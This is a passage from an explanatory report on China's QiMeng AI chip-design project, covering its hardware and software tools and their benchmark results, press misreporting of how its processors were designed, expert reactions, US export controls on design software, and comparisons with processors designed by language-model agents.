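ChipV-RTL solved 45.0% of the problems in RealBench, compared with 21.6% for the best earlier method. On a code-generation task from another recent benchmark, CVDP, it reached 61.5%, about 13 percentage points more than its predecessors. During debugging, however, the system receives feedback on where its outputs differ from those of a correct reference design, which an engineer working on a new module would not usually have.

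The group has continued to add hardware tools. QiMeng-SALV rewards a model for each output signal it gets right, so a partly correct module still helps with training. *EquivSVA* (2026) cites another tool, QiMeng-CodeV-SVA, which trains models to write assertions. Assertions are formal statements of how a circuit must behave, and engineers use them in verification.

### Translating and speeding up software

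A new chip is of little use without software, and most AI software is written for Nvidia's processors. Tensor programs carry out the large array calculations in AI, and QiMeng-Xpiler translates them between the programming languages of Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cambricon, the Chinese company with close ties to the project.

The tool splits a translation into a series of smaller transformations. For each one, a language model drafts the new code and tests check whether it still gives the right results. If it does not, the tool traces the fault to a small fragment, such as a wrong loop limit, and a solver works out a replacement that behaves like the original. The tool separately searches for the order of transformations and the settings that make the program run fastest.

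Across the 12 directions of translation, between 86.9% and 100% of the programs Xpiler translated computed correct results, with an average of about 95%. Its benefit over a language model alone depends heavily on the target. GPT-4 alone succeeded 96.4% of the time when translating from Nvidia's language to AMD's, which closely resembles it. From Nvidia's to Cambricon's, GPT-4 succeeded 7.7% of the time and OpenAI's o1 48.2%, while Xpiler reached 91.7%. Because about 5% of translations fail on average, programmers still have to test every one, but they can correct software after release.

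QiMeng-GEMM writes code for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing time in large AI models. Its prompts describe the target chip and common ways of speeding up the calculation. The tool then tries different combinations of these methods, measures how fast the code runs, and continues from the best versions. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues report these speeds:

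| Processor | GPT-4o alone | Existing library | QiMeng-GEMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| C910, RISC-V (billion operations per second) | 0.09 | 4.85 (OpenBLAS) | 10.23 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 (trillion operations per second) | 1.65 | 12.78 (cuBLAS) | 14.16 |
| Nvidia A100 (trillion operations per second) | 4.71 | 18.97 (cuBLAS) | 18.27 |

On the RISC-V board, the generated code was about twice as fast as OpenBLAS, an open-source library, at every size tested. On the A100, a processor for data centres, it reached 77% to 96% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library. The gains are largest where engineers have probably spent the least time on tuning, which makes the tool most useful for new chips that lack a mature library. The A100 test did not use the chip's tensor cores, the units built specially for this calculation. A later tool, QiMeng-TensorOp, uses them and reaches 98% to 106% of cuBLAS's speed.

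AutoOS uses a language model to choose among roughly 15,000 Linux kernel settings. After about a day of trials, it raised one RISC-V board's benchmark score by 25.6%. QiMeng-Kernel, a 2026 conference paper, separates planning optimisations for graphics processors from writing the code, and Zhang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 7.3 times.

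## 2023 to 2026: how outsiders received the claims

The press covered QiMeng in two waves. In mid-2023, reporters described the learning method behind QiMeng-CPU-v1 fairly accurately but repeated the team's boldest figures without checking them. In June 2025, after the team published its paper on the whole QiMeng system, several reports wrongly credited a language model with designing the processors.

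### The 2023 reports

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* correctly explained that the program had built a Binary Speculation Diagram from inputs and outputs, without code written by engineers. It also repeated the claim that this was about 1,000 times faster than a human team, without mentioning that the figure compares hours of labour with elapsed hours. RISC-V International (2023), the body that maintains the instruction set, reposted the article's opening under the same title.

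The Decoder reported in *Chinese researchers show CPU designed by AI* that the AI had produced "a working chip in just under five hours". This is wrong because the five hours covered only the core's logic, and the factory still had to make the chip. The article also repeated the overstated claim that the AI had discovered the von Neumann architecture.

Tom's Hardware remarked that some people might mock a new chip only about as fast as an i486. That criticism is fair of v1 as a product but not as research, and the team worked on speed in later papers. In 2024 the Institute of Computing Technology described a method that divides a circuit into pipeline stages by analysing the dependencies between individual gates. The method raised performance by 57% on average. In some cases its pipelines also beat human designs, with 31% higher throughput on average. Zhang and colleagues put the throughput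 gain at 37%.

### The 2025 reports

On 10 June 2025 China's state-run Global Times reported that a Chinese team had developed the world's first AI-based automated system for designing processor chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Develops World's First AI-Based Automated Processor Chip Design System*. Similar reports followed within days, but many were second-hand, so their number doesn't show that anyone had checked the claims. TechNode, for example, drew on the Chinese site IThome, and Tom's Hardware drew on the South China Morning Post.

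The main error was the claim that a language model had turned performance requirements into a processor design. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China claims to have developed the world's first AI-designed processor* also said that an "LLM turned performance requests into CPU architecture". SlashGear's *AI Just Helped Design A CPU, Here's Why That Matters* said that the team had trained a language model to turn performance specifications into a complete plan for the chip. Neither processor was designed this way. The program behind v1 didn't start from a performance request, since its only goal was correct outputs. The dates should also have raised doubts, because v1 went to the factory in December 2021, nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

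Chinese reporters made the same connection. In *让AI自己设计芯片,中国科学院发布“启蒙”系统* ("Letting AI design chips itself: the Chinese Academy of Sciences releases the QiMeng system"), Wu and Gu (吴 and 谷) wrote that the system relies on large models and other AI techniques to design CPUs automatically, and gave v1 and v2 as its results.

The team's own presentation encouraged this mistake. Zhang and colleagues introduce the processors in a chapter on applications that QiMeng developed by "leveraging LPCM and Hardware/Software Design Agents". They state that neither processor used the LPCM, the planned chip-design model, only after giving the results for both. The abstract discusses language models and agents but doesn't mention the Boolean method.

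Other mistakes were smaller. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Unveils World's First Fully Automated AI Chip Design System* (2025) described v1 as "capable of completing the entire front-end design" of a processor in five hours, which confuses the chip with the program that designed it. The South China Morning Post article, which a user copied to the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, passed on a claim that QiMeng could design a chip for self-driving cars in days instead of weeks. Weeks is far too short for a whole chip of that kind, since a leading-edge design takes 18 to 36 months (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor*, 2026). "Fully automated" was also premature, because the team had not yet trained the LPCM or completed the two agents.

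### What specialists said

A short web search, which returned almost only English pages, found only one named industry figure who had assessed the work, Woz Ahmed, a former chief strategy officer of the British chip designer Imagination Technologies. Lu interviewed him for *China looks to AI-generated chip design as US tightens EDA chokehold* in 2023. Ahmed said the "real test" would be a more complex chip on a new manufacturing process, with demanding limits on power, speed and area. Automation would have to match experienced engineers on those measures and on how easily the chip can be tested and manufactured.

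The claims are still unsettled by that standard, because the team has published no results from a finished v2 chip and has compared v2 with Arm's Cortex-A53 only on speed.

TrendForce relayed similar cautions from two trade publications. EE Times China wrote that QiMeng had yet to be shown to be stable at scale and still needed a supporting ecosystem. Tech Wire Asia wrote that designers must also consider manufacturing yield, heat, electromagnetic safety and reliability over decades, and that current AI systems struggle to handle all of these together. It expected the first uses to be in chips for specialised tasks.

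Some readers of Tom's Hardware raised more specific doubts in the comments. bit_user listed features that a true rival to the Cortex-A53 would need, including the 64-bit operation and vector arithmetic that v2 lacks, and also wondered whether v2 could run a full operating system, which it can. Another reader, jp7189, was misled by the press's error and suspected that the AI had reproduced an Arm core from its training data. That would be a serious objection to a processor written by a language model, but v2's predictors were learned from simulated programs.

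IJCAI's reviewers accepted the papers on both processors, though conference reviewers do not normally rebuild the hardware. The World Internet Conference quotes Nature News as calling v1 "good news for Chinese chip development". It also reports that the CodeV models, which write Verilog, have been downloaded more than 32,000 times and cited by researchers at Nvidia, Intel and other companies. The downloads and citations show interest in those models but are not evidence about the processors.

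### Could others repeat the work?

None of these reports mentions an outside group that has repeated the learning run or tested a v1 chip. Anyone who had the program could repeat the run with little computing time, at most 340 server-hours.

It is unclear how much of the necessary material is public. Zhang and colleagues call QiMeng open-source on its website, and the team has also described the v2 resources as open. The link to the v2 project was broken when Tom's Hardware tried it in June 2025. The 2023 preprint on v1 does not mention releasing the learning program, the Verilog or the netlist, or supplying chips to other laboratories.

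With the Verilog for v1, outsiders could settle two of the main questions about it. They could synthesise the design and count the gates that remain, and they could run an equivalence checker, a program that either proves that two circuits compute the same function or finds an input on which they differ. Cheng and colleagues note that their method works well with Formality, a checker made by the American company Synopsys, and the core that their own engineers had designed was a suitable circuit for comparison. A proof that the two cores match would be much stronger evidence than a billion test instructions, but the preprint reports only tests on FPGAs and on the finished chip.

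### US limits on design software

The 2025 announcement came during a trade dispute over EDA tools. In late May the US Commerce Department had notified Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA of new export controls on their software. The three companies took 82% of EDA revenue in China in 2024, according to a Morgan Stanley note quoted in the article on SemiWiki.

Several reports therefore presented QiMeng as a way around the controls. In *China rolls out AI chip design system 'Qimeng'*, Chang and Li called it a major move to reduce dependence on American design software. SlashGear wrote that such advances would help China "circumvent the restrictions".

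The Commerce Department withdrew the new controls in early July 2025, and the three companies resumed sales. A narrower 2022 rule on software for designing the most advanced transistors stayed in place.

Even if the controls had lasted, the method behind v1 could not have replaced the restricted tools, because it produces Verilog, which most of those tools take as input. Cheng and colleagues say that Synopsys's Design Compiler could optimise the learned circuit further. Synthesis seems to have removed many of v1's gates, so learned logic may need such software more than an engineer's design does.

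The method saves engineers' time, which is also scarce in China. Wu and Gu write that the country has far too few processor designers to meet demand. An LPCM that produced a layout directly from a specification could compete with EDA tools, but such a model is still only planned.

Other Chinese projects work on EDA tools more directly. Huawei has linked software from Chinese EDA developers into a working tool chain and tested it on an actual chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The city of Beijing plans to apply AI to chip design and production, according to Li's *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (2026). In 2023, Ahmed argued that AI was China's best hope for developing its own EDA tools, provided the country could get enough relevant training data. Progress will probably be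 slow. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (2026) cautioned that breaking American dominance is far from easy.

### Processors that language models did design

Other groups have used language models in the way the press wrongly said QiMeng did. An early example is *Chip-Chat* (2023), in which an experienced engineer designed an 8-bit processor in conversation with ChatGPT-4. The model wrote all the processor's Verilog and most of its specification, while the engineer steered the conversation and checked the results. The design had to fit Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small circuits on one chip, which limited it to 1,000 standard cells and 32 bytes of memory. Zhang and colleagues count 999 gates in the processor and list no speed for it.

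By 2026, agents could do far more alone. Design Conductor, an agent from the company Verkor, was given a 219-word document requesting a RISC-V core with a five-stage pipeline, along with the instruction set manuals and Spike, a software simulator of the instruction set. The agent wrote and reviewed a design plan, then wrote and tested each module. It then ran programs on the whole core and compared every result with Spike's. Once, when the core executed an instruction it should have discarded after a jump, the agent traced the fault to the logic that clears the pipeline. It later used timing reports from open-source layout tools to revise the Verilog and raise the clock speed.

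After 12 hours the agent had a complete layout with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz in the document. Unlike v1's five hours, the 12 hours include back-end work. Krishna and colleagues report a score of 3,261 on CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, which they compare to a 2011 Intel Celeron's.

The result is still less tangible than v1, because Verkor reports no manufactured chip and used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process that no factory runs. The agent's design plan also has caches that return data within a clock cycle, whereas v1 had to work with real memory. The paper's title calls the core "Linux-capable", but the tests described in the paper use smaller programs, such as CoreMark.

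The agent also relied on people more than the short document suggests. When the document didn't explicitly limit clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. It at times reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary program code, and once assumed that fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

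Two papers from October 2026 describe a larger human role. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple RISC-V core while a person suggested directions such as running several instructions at once. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) reports on a student competition that prepared eleven designs for manufacture, and it rejects the idea that a language model had "autonomously designed a correct chip". The projects compare as follows:

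| Project | Starting point | What people did | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| QiMeng-CPU-v1 | Simulator or existing processor, and test cases | Prepared the oracle and handled the back end | Working 65 nm chip at 300 MHz |
| *Chip-Chat* | Conversation about an 8-bit processor | Steered the model and checked its work | Design intended for a shared chip |
| Design Conductor | 219-word document and a simulator | Wrote the document and ended the run | Layout for a model 7 nm process at 1.48 GHz |
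| *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* | Existing single-cycle core | Set goals, approved work and decided when to stop | Tests on an FPGA board |
| *From Prompts to Silicon* | Students' prompts | Directed the model's revisions | Eleven layouts ready for manufacture; the best two run at 57 and 71 MHz |

Many RISC-V cores are freely available online, so a language model that designs a processor may have seen similar designs in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that people in the industry raised this objection to Verkor's first processor. The objection does not apply to v1, because its learning program had only its oracle to draw on.

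Verkor's newer agent has since spent 80 hours building an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it generates text. The agent's training data probably contained far fewer examples of such a chip than of simple RISC-V cores, so the accelerator is better evidence that the agent can design something new.
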